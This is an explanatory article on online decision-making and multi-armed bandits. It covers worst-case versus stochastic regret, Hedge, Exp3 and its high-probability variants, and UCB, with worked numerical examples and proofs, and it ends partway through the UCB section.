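# Adversarial losses and contexts in online decision-making: worst-case regret and stochastic regret

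## What is online decision-making, and what does regret measure?

Online decision-making, or online learning, is the branch of machine learning that studies algorithms which make a sequence of choices and adjust as the results come in. "Online" here means the opposite of "batch" and doesn't refer to the internet. In batch learning, an algorithm analyses a body of training data once and is then used unchanged. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, describes online learning as a perpetual loop of collecting data, analysing it and acting on it. Examples include choosing which treatment to give the next patient, filtering spam, routing traffic through a network and placing advertisements.

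Regret, the usual measure of performance, is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in a given set, chosen in hindsight. Some results assume that the losses are independent draws from a fixed probability distribution. Others let an adversary choose the losses, even one that knows the learner's algorithm. Over T rounds, regret can grow as slowly as log T when the losses are random, but it generally grows like √T against an adversary.

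### The protocol

Consider a news website, an example that appears in Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. A visitor arrives, the site picks one headline to display, and the visitor clicks on it or does not. Each visit is a round, and the number of rounds, T, is the horizon. The headlines are the actions, or arms, and there are K of them. The learner is the algorithm that picks the headline, and the environment is everything else. Round t runs like this:

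1. The environment settles a context $x_t$ and, for every action $a$, a loss $\ell_t(a)$ between 0 and 1.
2. The learner sees the context, which at the website might be the visitor's location and device.
3. The learner picks an action $a_t$, possibly with the help of a random draw.
4. The learner suffers the loss $\ell_t(a_t)$, here 0 for a click and 1 for no click.
5. The learner receives some feedback about the losses of the round.

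Many papers, above all those on random losses, speak of rewards to maximise. Subtracting a reward from 1 turns it into a loss.

The last step comes in two main versions. With full information, the learner sees the losses of all K actions. For example, an investor who buys one stock can also see how the prices of all the others changed, because they are public. With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. The website records whether the visitor clicked on the headline it showed, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on another. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment faces the same limit. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler choosing among several machines sees only what the chosen one pays.) Some cases fall in between. A shopkeeper who makes a sale can infer that the customer would also have bought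 at any lower price, but not whether they would have bought at a higher one.

Under bandit feedback, unlike full information, an action that the learner never tries yields no data, so the learner must sometimes explore by taking actions that look inferior. Exploring may lead to a higher loss in that round than exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best so far. The learner can get stuck on a mediocre headline for good if it explores too little, and it shows bad headlines to more visitors than necessary if it explores too much.

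The best action can depend on the context. One headline may do well with visitors on phones and badly with visitors on desktops, so the site needs a good policy, which is a fixed rule that assigns an action to every context. With two kinds of device and three headlines, there are 3² = 9 policies. The policy class, written $\Pi$, is the set of policies against which the learner's performance will be judged, and N is the number of policies in it when that number is finite. An expert is a policy that the learner knows only through its advice, such as a human editor who recommends a headline for each visitor without explaining why. Without contexts, a policy is a single action repeated in every round.

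### Where losses and contexts come from

In the stochastic setting, the losses (and contexts, if any) are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Each headline has a fixed but unknown click rate among visitors of a given kind. The learner can't predict with certainty whether a particular visitor will click, but no adversary chooses the losses, and averages over past rounds are a reliable guide to future ones.

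Many real processes do not behave like that. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, give the example of repeatedly choosing a route for data packets across a network. The payoff from each route probably does not follow a stationary distribution, and the right statistical model may be hard or impossible to find. The paper therefore drops the statistical assumptions and allows any sequence of bounded payoffs. Researchers conventionally say that an adversary picks the sequence. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define the adversary as the mechanism that sets the payoffs, so it need not be malicious. It could be spammers who rewrite their messages to get past a filter, or a stock market whose participants may never have heard of the investor.

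An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of losses and contexts before play begins. It may know the learner's algorithm but cannot know how the learner's random draws will turn out. An adaptive adversary picks each round's losses and contexts after seeing the learner's earlier actions. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out, the distinction matters only if the learner randomises, since anyone who knows a deterministic algorithm can work out all its future moves in advance. Readers whose tastes shift in response to the stories a site shows them count as an adaptive adversary, even though nobody has any hostile intent.

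A regret bound that holds against every oblivious adversary also holds in the stochastic setting. If a learner's expected regret stays below the bound for each possible sequence, its average over randomly drawn sequences does too. The drawback is that the bound has to hold even for the worst sequence, however unlikely that sequence is in practice.

Losses can be random while contexts are arbitrary, or the reverse. Suppose that visitors of each type have stable tastes but arrive in an unpredictable order, with a wave from one country in the morning and a wave from another after a link goes viral. The contexts are then arbitrary, while the losses, given the context, are still random draws. If instead the mix of visitors stays the same from day to day but each headline goes stale at its own pace as the news changes, the contexts are stochastic and the losses are arbitrary. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi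 treat one problem with an arbitrary fixed sequence of contexts and adversarial losses, and another in which each context and its losses are drawn together, independently of other rounds.

### Computing regret

Regret after T rounds, relative to a policy class $\Pi$, is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t)\;-\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\pi(x_t)).$$

The first sum is the learner's total loss. The second term is the smallest total loss that any policy $\pi$ in the class would have had on the same contexts and losses. The minimum is outside the sum, so the same policy must be used in all T rounds.

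Here are five rounds at the website. A loss of 0 means that the visitor would have clicked on the headline.

| Round | Context | Politics | Sport | Science | Learner shows | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | phone | 1 | 0 | 1 | politics | 1 |
| 2 | desktop | 0 | 1 | 1 | sport | 1 |
| 3 | phone | 1 | 0 | 0 | sport | 0 |
| 4 | desktop | 0 | 1 | 0 | science | 0 |
| 5 | phone | 0 | 1 | 1 | sport | 1 |
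| Total | | 2 | 3 | 3 | | 3 |

The learner lost 3. If the class contains only the three constant policies, the best of them is "always politics" with a total loss of 2, and the regret is 3 − 2 = 1. If the class contains all nine policies, the best is "sport on phones, politics on desktops", which loses only in round 5. Its total loss is 1, so the regret is 2 for the same behaviour. Regret can also be negative. A learner that happened to show a clickable headline in all five rounds would have lost nothing, so its regret against the nine policies would be −1.

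Under bandit feedback, the website would observe only the contexts, its own choices and the last column of this table, which covers 5 of the 15 losses, so it could not compute its regret, even afterwards. This is one reason researchers rely so heavily on proofs, which bound an algorithm's regret before anyone runs it.

### Pseudo-regret

When losses or actions are random, regret is random as well, and there are two ways to average it. Expected regret is the plain average $\mathbb{E}[R_T]$. Pseudo-regret is

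$$\bar R_T=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t)\Big]\;-\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\pi(x_t))\Big].$$

Expected regret and pseudo-regret differ in the order of the minimum and the expectation. Expected regret compares the learner with the policy that had the lowest total loss on the losses that actually occurred, even if luck contributed. Pseudo-regret compares the learner with the policy that has the lowest expected total loss, which someone who knew the probabilities could identify before the first round. Slivkins calls these policies the best arm in hindsight and the best arm in foresight. The average of a minimum is never larger than the minimum of the averages, so pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret.

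Seldin gives an example in which expected regret is much larger than pseudo-regret. In each round, each action's loss is 0 or 1, decided by a separate toss of a fair coin. No action is better than any other, so every learner has an expected loss of T/2 and a pseudo-regret of exactly zero. With three headlines and 10,000 rounds, however, the luckiest headline's total loss is on average about 42 below the expected 5,000, so the learner's expected regret is about 42. For K actions, expected regret is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12 T\ln K}$, and it is close to this bound when K and T are both large. The learner could not have avoided this regret, which arises because its loss is compared with that of whichever action turned out luckiest.

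For this reason, researchers normally use pseudo-regret in the stochastic setting, and the logarithmic bounds there apply to pseudo-regret. Against an oblivious adversary with a fixed sequence of losses, the comparison term contains no randomness, so the two notions coincide.

Regret is harder to interpret when the adversary is adaptive. It is usually defined by comparing the learner's loss with that of the policy that does best on the losses that occurred. But if the learner had followed that policy from the start, the adversary would have seen different actions and might have produced different losses, so regret no longer measures what the learner would have gained by switching.

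### Regret is relative

Regret measures how much more the learner loses than the best policy in the class, so low regret doesn't imply low loss. Suppose that no visitor to a website ever clicks on anything, so every action has a loss of 1 in each of the T rounds. The learner's total loss is T, the worst possible, but every policy's total is also T, so the regret is 0. Now suppose that on a second website, with 10,000 visitors, the learner's total loss is 600 and the best policy's would have been 500. The regret is 100, higher than on the first site, even though 9,400 of the second site's visitors clicked.

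A learner's total loss is the best policy's loss plus the regret, and a regret bound limits only the regret. A no-regret algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round goes to zero. Despite the name, its total regret may keep growing forever, and its average loss per round only has to fall to about that of the best policy in the class. If that policy is wrong half the time, the learner may be too.

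The choice of class therefore matters as much as the choice of algorithm. If $\Pi$ contains only poor policies, the algorithm is only guaranteed to do about as well as a poor policy. Adding policies can lower the loss of the best one but never raise it, so a larger class can make the benchmark more demanding, as happened in the table when the class grew from three policies to nine.

### Why the comparison is with a fixed policy

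The best action of each round is too strong a comparator, because no learner can keep its shortfall against it small, even when the losses are just noise. In the table, this comparator loses nothing, since every visitor would have clicked on at least one headline, and the learner's shortfall is 3.

In the earlier example with three coin-toss headlines, the learner loses 1/2 per round on average whatever it does, because the coming tosses are independent of everything it has seen. The best headline of the round has a loss of 1 only if all three coins come up 1, which happens with probability 1/8. The learner therefore falls behind by 3/8 per round on average, or 3,750 over 10,000 rounds. With K headlines, the expected shortfall over T rounds is $\left(\tfrac12-2^{-K}\right)T$, which grows in proportion to T. Every algorithm has this same expected shortfall, even with full information, so we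 cannot use it to tell good algorithms from bad ones.

The best fixed headline in the same game is ahead by only about 42. A fixed policy stays the same in good rounds and bad ones, so most of its luck cancels out. A learner has a chance to detect a lead that is consistent over many rounds.

Other comparators lie between these two. Auer and colleagues observe that regret cannot stay small against every possible sequence of actions, and they measure how hard a sequence is, roughly by how many times it switches from one action to another. Their guarantees hold for all sequences at once, but weaken as the number of switches rises and become trivial for sequences that switch almost constantly. Regret against the best single action is the special case with no switches, which they call "weak regret" but which is simply called "regret" in most later work.

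### Two traditions

The stochastic side of the subject began with medical trials. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, considered two treatments of unknown merit and patients who need treatment before the evidence is complete. Thompson defended using data, "however meagre, as a guide to action" (quoted by Seldin). Experimenters commonly fixed the size of each treatment group before the experiment began. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, attributed this partly to mathematical difficulty and partly to history, because statisticians had been "consulted, if at all, only after the experiment was over". Robbins proposed a theory in which the sample sizes would depend on the observations themselves. A National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) lists sequential experimentation among the research areas that Robbins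 created between 1951 and 1956. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Robbins showed that log T is the slowest asymptotic growth rate of regret that a strategy can achieve in the stochastic bandit problem.

The adversarial side came from game theory. In 1957 James Hannan studied a player who faces the same game repeatedly, knows the game's payoffs and sees the opponent's moves, which amounts to full information. Game theorists call a strategy Hannan-consistent if its regret per round goes to zero with probability 1. In 1968 Alfredo Baños considered a player who sees only its own payoff. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that this is exactly the bandit problem with an adaptive adversary, though the connection went unrecognised for a long time.

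Computer scientists arrived at similar questions through prediction. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, published in 1994, combines the advice of many experts and lowers an expert's weight after each mistake. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed a variant for choosing among actions with full information, then worked with Peter Auer and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi to extend the method to bandit feedback. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) replaced the gambler's honest slot machines with machines whose payoffs an adversary controls. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi credit the four researchers with making the link to the statisticians' problem apparent by coining the name "nonstochastic multi-armed bandit problem".

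## How can a learner do well when every loss is chosen against it?

No deterministic learner can keep its regret small against an adversary. Even an oblivious adversary that knows the algorithm can work out every move in advance. With two actions, the adversary puts a loss of 1 on the action the learner is about to take and 0 on the other, so the learner loses T over T rounds. Each round adds only one unit of loss, so the two actions' losses total T, and the better action loses at most T/2. The regret is at least the remaining T/2, as Wang, Li and colleagues show in *Lecture 5* (2018).

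The regret an adversary can force grows with the number of actions. Chi (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, spreads the same T units of loss over K actions, so the best action loses at most T/K and the regret is at least (1 − 1/K)T. With ten headlines, the regret is at least 90% of the largest possible.

Follow the leader, the rule of taking the action with the lowest total loss so far, shows how this happens. Suppose a website has two headlines and sees the losses of both after every round.

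| Round | Politics' total before the round | Sport's total before the round | Learner shows | Loss of politics | Loss of sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | either | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | sport | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | politics | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | sport | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | politics | 1 | 0 |

The half-unit of loss in round 1 prevents another tie. From round 2 on, the leader starts each round half a unit ahead and then takes a loss of 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner loses at least 9,999, while each headline on its own loses about 5,000.

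Follow the leader works well when the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the learner sees all of them. Its pseudo-regret then stays below a constant however long the game lasts, a result that Seldin sets as an exercise. It is weak against an adversary because a tiny change in the total losses can switch its choice completely.

A learner that tossed a fair coin in every round would do much better on the sequence in the table. Its expected loss would be half a unit per round from round 2 on, so it would do about as well as either headline. The adversary may know that the coin is fair, but it can't predict the result of a toss. If it could see the result before setting the losses, it could put a loss of 1 on the chosen headline every time, and the learner would do no better than a deterministic one. The adversary must therefore set each round's losses without seeing the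 learner's random choice for that round.

But coin tossing alone isn't enough. If sport has a loss of 0 in every round and politics a loss of 1, the coin-tosser's expected regret is T/2. A good learner has to shift probability gradually towards the actions that have done well.

### Hedge

The Hedge algorithm, also called exponential weights, does this under full information. Let $L_{t-1}(a)$ be the total loss of action $a$ over the first $t-1$ rounds. In round $t$, Hedge gives each action the weight $e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(a)}$ and draws an action with probability proportional to its weight:

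$$p_t(a)=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(b)}}.$$

After the round, the learner adds the new losses to the totals and repeats. The number $\eta>0$ is the learning rate. If it is close to zero, the probabilities stay almost equal whatever the losses are. If it is very large, nearly all the probability goes to the current leader, and Hedge becomes follow the leader.

Setting $\eta=\ln 2\approx0.69$ makes the arithmetic easy, because each unit of loss then halves an action's weight. Here is Hedge on the first three rounds of the earlier three-headline example, without the contexts. Each cell lists politics, sport and science in that order.

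| Round | Weights | Probabilities | Losses | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 1, 0, 0 | 2/5 |

Sport is the favourite in round 2, so the adversary gives it a loss of 1. Hedge had put only half its probability on sport, so its expected loss is 3/4, whereas follow the leader would have lost 1. Over the three rounds, Hedge's expected loss is about 1.82. Sport, the best headline, has lost 1 in total, so the expected regret is about 0.82.

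### Why Hedge's regret is small

The proof tracks the total weight of all the actions, $W_t=\sum_a e^{-\eta L_t(a)}$. In the table, it starts at 3 and falls to 2, 5/4 and then 1. It falls quickly when the learner's expected loss is high, because the learner's probabilities are proportional to the weights. But it cannot fall below the weight of the best action. So if the learner's total loss is high, the best action's total loss must be high too.

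To make this precise, write $m_t=\sum_a p_t(a)\ell_t(a)$ for the learner's expected loss in round $t$. In that round, each action's weight shrinks by the factor $e^{-\eta\ell_t(a)}$, so

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_a p_t(a)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(a)}\;\le\;e^{-\eta m_t+\eta^2/8}.$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which applies to any random quantity between 0 and 1. Here the random quantity is the loss of an action drawn from $p_t$. The total weight starts at $W_0=K$, so multiplying the ratios for all T rounds gives

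$$W_T\;\le\;K\,e^{-\eta\sum_t m_t+\eta^2T/8}.$$

If the best action has a total loss of $L^*$, then $W_T\ge e^{-\eta L^*}$. Combining the two bounds on $W_T$, taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ yields

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The left-hand side is the expected regret. The argument's only assumptions about the losses are that they lie between 0 and 1 and do not depend on the current draw.

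The term $\ln K/\eta$ is the cost of starting with equal weights, and it is large when the learner adapts slowly. The term $\eta T/8$ is the cost of reacting to each round's losses, and it is large when the learner adapts fast. They are equal, and their sum is smallest, at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, where

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln K}.$$

For two headlines and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 59, while follow the leader has a regret of about 5,000 on the bad sequence. For ten headlines the bound is about 107, with a learning rate of 0.043, so a full unit of loss lowers a headline's weight by only about 4%. The constant in the bound can't be improved in general, because the fair-coin losses of the previous section force this much regret on every learner when K and T are both large. Seldin calls such an exact match between upper and lower bounds extremely rare.

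### Estimating losses that the learner didn't see

Hedge needs the loss of every action in every round, but under bandit feedback the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. If it counted the missing losses as zero, an action would look good simply because the learner rarely takes it. Suppose that two headlines both lose 1/2 per round on average and the site shows one of them 90% of the time. The recorded losses would grow by an average of 0.45 per round for that headline and 0.05 for the other.

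Importance weighting corrects this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it. The estimate $\hat\ell_t(a)$ is $\ell_t(a)/p_t(a)$ for the action the learner took and 0 for every other action.

If the site shows a headline with probability 1/10 and it has a loss of 1, the estimate is 10. In the other nine cases out of ten, the estimate is 0. On average it is 1, the true loss. In general,

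$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\ell_t(a)\big]=p_t(a)\cdot\frac{\ell_t(a)}{p_t(a)}+\big(1-p_t(a)\big)\cdot0=\ell_t(a),$$

so the estimate is unbiased for every action, including those that the learner did not take.

The drawback of this estimate is its variance. Its average square is $\ell_t(a)^2/p_t(a)$, so its variance is $\ell_t(a)^2\,(1/p_t(a)-1)$. For a loss of 1, the variance is 1 when the probability is 1/2, 9 when it is 1/10 and 999 when it is 1/1,000. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the actions the learner rarely takes, which are the ones whose estimated losses have been high.

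### Exp3

Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", is Hedge with these estimates in place of the true losses. In each round the learner draws an action from the current probabilities, observes its loss, divides that loss by the action's probability, and uses the result to lower only that action's weight.

Exp3's weights jump much more than Hedge's. With three equally weighted headlines and $\eta=\ln2$ again, a learner that shows politics and suffers a loss of 1 estimates the loss as 3. The weight of politics then falls to 1/8 of its previous value, and its probability drops from 1/3 to 1/17. Under Hedge, the same loss would only halve the weight, so Exp3 needs a smaller learning rate.

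Auer and colleagues stated the original algorithm in terms of rewards and had it pick an action uniformly at random in a small fraction of rounds. They proved a regret bound of $2.63\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. Seldin explains why the version with losses doesn't need these random rounds. With rewards, taking an action raises its estimated total and makes the learner more likely to take it again, so the learner can get stuck on that action. With losses, taking an action can only raise its estimated total loss, which makes the learner more likely to take other actions.

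The proof for losses follows the one for Hedge but cannot use Hoeffding's lemma in the same way, because the estimates can be far above 1. It uses the inequality $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$, which holds for all $x\ge0$. Write $\hat m_t=\sum_a p_t(a)\hat\ell_t(a)$ for the estimated counterpart of $m_t$, and $\hat v_t=\sum_a p_t(a)\hat\ell_t(a)^2$ for the same sum with squared estimates. For any fixed action $j$, the total-weight argument then gives

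$$\sum_t\big(\hat m_t-\hat\ell_t(j)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_t\hat v_t+\frac{\ln K}{\eta}.$$

Now average over the learner's draws against an oblivious adversary. The sum of the $\hat m_t$ becomes the learner's expected total loss, and the sum of the $\hat\ell_t(j)$ becomes the true total loss of action $j$, since the estimates are unbiased. That leaves $\hat v_t$ on the right, where the variance enters. An action with a small probability has a huge average square, but $\hat v_t$ multiplies it by that same small probability, so the average of $\hat v_t$, given the past, is

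$$\sum_a p_t(a)\cdot\frac{\ell_t(a)^2}{p_t(a)}=\sum_a\ell_t(a)^2\;\le\;K.$$

The probabilities cancel, a step that Seldin says is known as "the bandit magic". The expected regret is therefore at most $\ln K/\eta+\eta KT/2$. With the best learning rate, $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\;\le\;\sqrt{2KT\ln K}.$$

### The price of seeing only one loss

For K = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 107 for Hedge and about 679 for Exp3. The ratio is $2\sqrt K$, or about 6.3, but only part of it comes from the missing feedback. The Exp3 proof uses a cruder inequality than Hoeffding's lemma, and a proof for Hedge based on that inequality would give $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$, about 215. The remaining factor, $\sqrt K\approx3.2$, comes from seeing one loss per round instead of ten.

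No bandit algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{KT}$, so the factor $\sqrt{K}$ is unavoidable. The Exp3 bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$, which a later algorithm, Tsallis-INF, removes.

The gap between Hedge and Exp3 is larger when measured in rounds. Hedge's bound guarantees an average regret of about 0.011 per round after 10,000 rounds, while Exp3's bound guarantees the same level only after 400,000.

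Bandit feedback also rules out some improvements that are possible with full information. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Gerchinovitz, 2016) proves that worst-case regret under bandit feedback does not improve even if a single action is the best one in every round, and does not shrink in proportion when the losses of all the actions in a round lie close together. With full information, a learner can subtract the smallest loss of the round from all the others and work with the differences. With bandit feedback, it cannot tell whether a high loss is due to a poor choice of action or to a round in which every action had a high loss.

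### Good on average, bad in some runs

The Exp3 bound limits the average regret over the learner's random draws, so the regret in a single run can be much higher. An average of 679 could mean a regret of 679 every time, or a regret of zero in nine runs out of ten and 6,790 in the tenth.

Hedge avoids this problem against an oblivious adversary. It receives every action's loss in each round, whichever action it draws, so its probabilities do not depend on its earlier draws. The only noise comes from the draws, and in 99% of runs with 10,000 rounds it adds less than about 152 to the regret.

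In Exp3, the draws also determine what the learner finds out, so one unlucky draw can affect its behaviour for a long time. Suppose there are ten headlines, the learning rate is 0.0068 (the best choice for 10,000 rounds), and one headline's probability has fallen to 1/1,000. If the learner shows that headline and suffers a loss of 1, the estimated loss for that round is 1,000, and the headline's probability drops to about one in a million. Even if the headline has no further losses, the learner will almost never show it until the estimated losses of the others have risen by a comparable amount. If they lose 1/2 per round, that takes about 2,000 rounds.

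Auer and colleagues worked out how bad this could be for their version of Exp3. Ignoring K, a single estimate can have a variance of about $\sqrt T$, so the total over T rounds can be about $T^{3/2}$. The regret in a run might then be as large as $T^{3/4}$. For a million rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

Their remedy was a modified algorithm, Exp3.P, which gives a bonus to rarely chosen actions and picks an action uniformly at random in a fixed share of rounds. Wang and colleagues present a later tuning with regret of at most $5.15\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the learner picks uniformly in about 5% of rounds, or roughly 500 times. It keeps doing this even after it has found a good action, which adds a lot to its loss if most of the others are bad.

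### Exp3-IX

Many researchers believed that such forced exploration was essential for a guarantee that holds with high probability. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that it is not. The algorithm, Exp3-IX, changes only the denominator of the estimate:

$$\tilde\ell_t(a)=\begin{cases}\ell_t(a)/\big(p_t(a)+\gamma\big) & \text{if } a_t=a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. "IX" stands for "implicit exploration", which *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes as "merely pretending to explore". The learner draws from the same kind of probabilities as in Exp3, but no estimate can exceed $1/\gamma$.

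In the example of the unlucky headline, the recommended $\gamma$ is half the learning rate, or 0.0034. The estimate after the bad draw is then about 228 instead of 1,000, and the headline's probability falls to about 1/5,000 instead of one in a million. The estimates are now too low on average, slightly for actions the learner takes often and by a large amount for those it rarely takes. This bias favours the rarely taken actions, so the learner is less likely to stop taking one of them permanently.

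Why does this help in every run and not just on average? For Exp3, the proof replaced the estimated total loss of the best action with its true total, which is valid only after averaging. In a single run, the estimate may be far too high. Neu's proof shows that this rarely happens with the new estimates:

1. For each action and round, $2\gamma\tilde\ell_t(a)\le\ln\big(1+2\gamma\hat\ell_t(a)\big)$, where $\hat\ell_t(a)$ is the ordinary importance-weighted estimate.
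2. That estimate is unbiased, so, given the past, the average of $e^{2\gamma\tilde\ell_t(a)}$ is at most $1+2\gamma\ell_t(a)$, which is at most $e^{2\gamma\ell_t(a)}$.
3. Combining the rounds, the average of $\exp\big(2\gamma\sum_t(\tilde\ell_t(a)-\ell_t(a))\big)$ is at most 1.
4. A non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 exceeds $K/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/K$ (Markov's inequality). With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore, no action's estimated total exceeds its true total by more than $\ln(K/\delta)/(2\gamma)$.

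A larger $\gamma$ tightens this limit but increases the bias, which costs at most about $\gamma KT$ in regret. With $\eta=2\gamma=\sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, Neu obtains

$$R_T\;\le\;2\sqrt{2KT\ln K}+\left(\sqrt{\frac{2KT}{\ln K}}+1\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner doesn't have to choose $\delta$ in advance, because the same run satisfies the bound for every value of $\delta$.

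The extra certainty makes the bound larger. For ten actions, 10,000 rounds and $\delta$ = 1%, it is about 2,920, more than four times Exp3's bound on expected regret. That is 0.29 per round, which is weak when losses lie between 0 and 1, but it falls to 0.029 per round after a million rounds. If the designer fixes $\delta$ beforehand and tunes the algorithm to it, the main term becomes $2\sqrt{2KT\ln(K/\delta)}$, or about 2,350 for 10,000 rounds, compared with 4,280 for Exp3.P. Gerchinovitz's lower bounds show that high-probability guarantees of this kind are close to the best possible.

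Neu also compared the three bandit algorithms in a simulation with ten actions and a million rounds. Eight actions had a mean loss of 0.5 throughout, and a ninth had 0.4. The tenth had 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, so its total loss eventually fell below the ninth's. Neu ran each algorithm 50 times at each of many learning rates, from a hundredth to a hundred times the theoretical value. Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P, and after the change it was much less sensitive to the learning rate than Exp3. The simulation shows that the forced exploration in Exp3.P can increase regret in practice, though a single test problem can't show how an algorithm does on its worst sequence.

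In several of Neu's experiments, the algorithms with implicit exploration took every action roughly $\sqrt T$ times, although their design did not require it. Neu left open whether near-optimal regret requires that much exploration.

### When one action reveals the losses of others

*Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (Kocák, Neu and colleagues, 2014) introduced implicit exploration for problems between bandit feedback and full information, where taking one action also reveals the losses of some others. The extra regret from missing feedback then depends on the independence number $\alpha$, the size of the largest set of actions in which none reveals the loss of another. This number ranges from $1$ with full information to $K$ with bandit feedback. Neu proved a high-probability regret bound of order $\sqrt{\alpha T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

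Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, apply this idea to a language model that should say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. The model answers if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and the learner's actions are the possible thresholds. Users give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to the response they see. In each round, the confidence score splits the thresholds into two groups. Those at or below the score all produce the same answer, and those above it all make the model abstain. Feedback on one response therefore reveals the loss of every threshold in the group that produced it. Adding these inferred losses to Exp3-IX reduces the expected regret bound for H thresholds from order $\sqrt{TH\ln H}$ to order $\sqrt{T\ln H}$, the same order as with full information. With 1,000 thresholds, that removes a factor of about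 32.

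## Why can regret grow like log T in one setting and like √T in the other?

Exp3's regret bound grows like √T whatever the losses are. When the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, other bandit algorithms have pseudo-regret that grows only like log T. The difference depends mostly on whether the gap between the best action and the others stays the same as the horizon grows. The adversary is only part of the explanation, because random losses can also force regret of order √T.

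### Where the logarithm comes from

Suppose that a website has two headlines. Visitors ignore the politics headline 40% of the time and the sport headline 50% of the time, so the mean losses are 0.4 and 0.5. The gap, Δ, is an action's mean loss minus that of the best action. Here it is 0.1, so each time the site shows sport, it loses 0.1 more on average than if it had shown politics. In general, if $N_T(a)$ is the number of times the learner takes action $a$ in T rounds, then

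$$\bar R_T=\sum_a\Delta(a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[N_T(a)\big].$$

Bounding the pseudo-regret therefore comes down to counting how often the learner takes each of the worse actions.

Seldin starts with a learner that knows the gap and the horizon but not which headline is better. It shows each headline $n$ times, then shows the one with the lower average loss for the rest of the game. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent losses between 0 and 1 exceeds its mean by $r$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nr^2}$, and the same limit holds for falling short by $r$. The learner can choose the wrong headline only if at least one of the two averages is off by Δ/2 or more, so the probability of a mistake is at most $2e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. A mistake costs at most ΔT, and the trial phase costs $n\Delta$. Together,

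$$\bar R_T\;\le\;n\Delta+2\Delta T\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}.$$

The cost of a mistake grows in proportion to T, but its probability falls exponentially with the number of trials. A number of trials that grows like log T is therefore enough to cancel the T. The best choice is $n=2\ln(T\Delta^2)/\Delta^2$, which gives

$$\bar R_T\;\le\;\frac{2\big(\ln(T\Delta^2)+1\big)}{\Delta}.$$

With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the learner tries each headline about 921 times, and its pseudo-regret is at most about 112. With a million rounds, it tries each headline about 1,842 times, and the bound is about 204.

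The gap is in the bound's denominator, so a smaller gap makes the bound larger. Halving the gap halves the regret from showing the wrong headline once, but the learner needs about four times as many trials to identify that headline.

In practice the learner rarely knows the gap. Slivkins shows that it can still keep regret at about $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor, by choosing a suitable length for its trial phase. For a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. No algorithm that fixes its trial phase in advance, and learns only from that phase, can do better than order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. Another simple method explores at random in round $t$ with a probability that falls like $1/t$. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that this method achieves logarithmic regret if the designer knows a lower bound on the smallest gap, but that its performance degrades quickly if the bound is not tight.

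### UCB

UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", needs to know neither the gap nor the horizon. It works by optimism. For each action, the learner works out the best mean that is still plausible given the data, and it takes the action for which this value is best. With rewards, the best plausible mean is an upper bound, hence the name. With losses it is a lower bound, and in round $t$ the learner takes the action with the smallest value of

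$$\hat\mu_{t-1}(a)-\sqrt{\frac{3\ln t}{2N_{t-1}(a)}},$$

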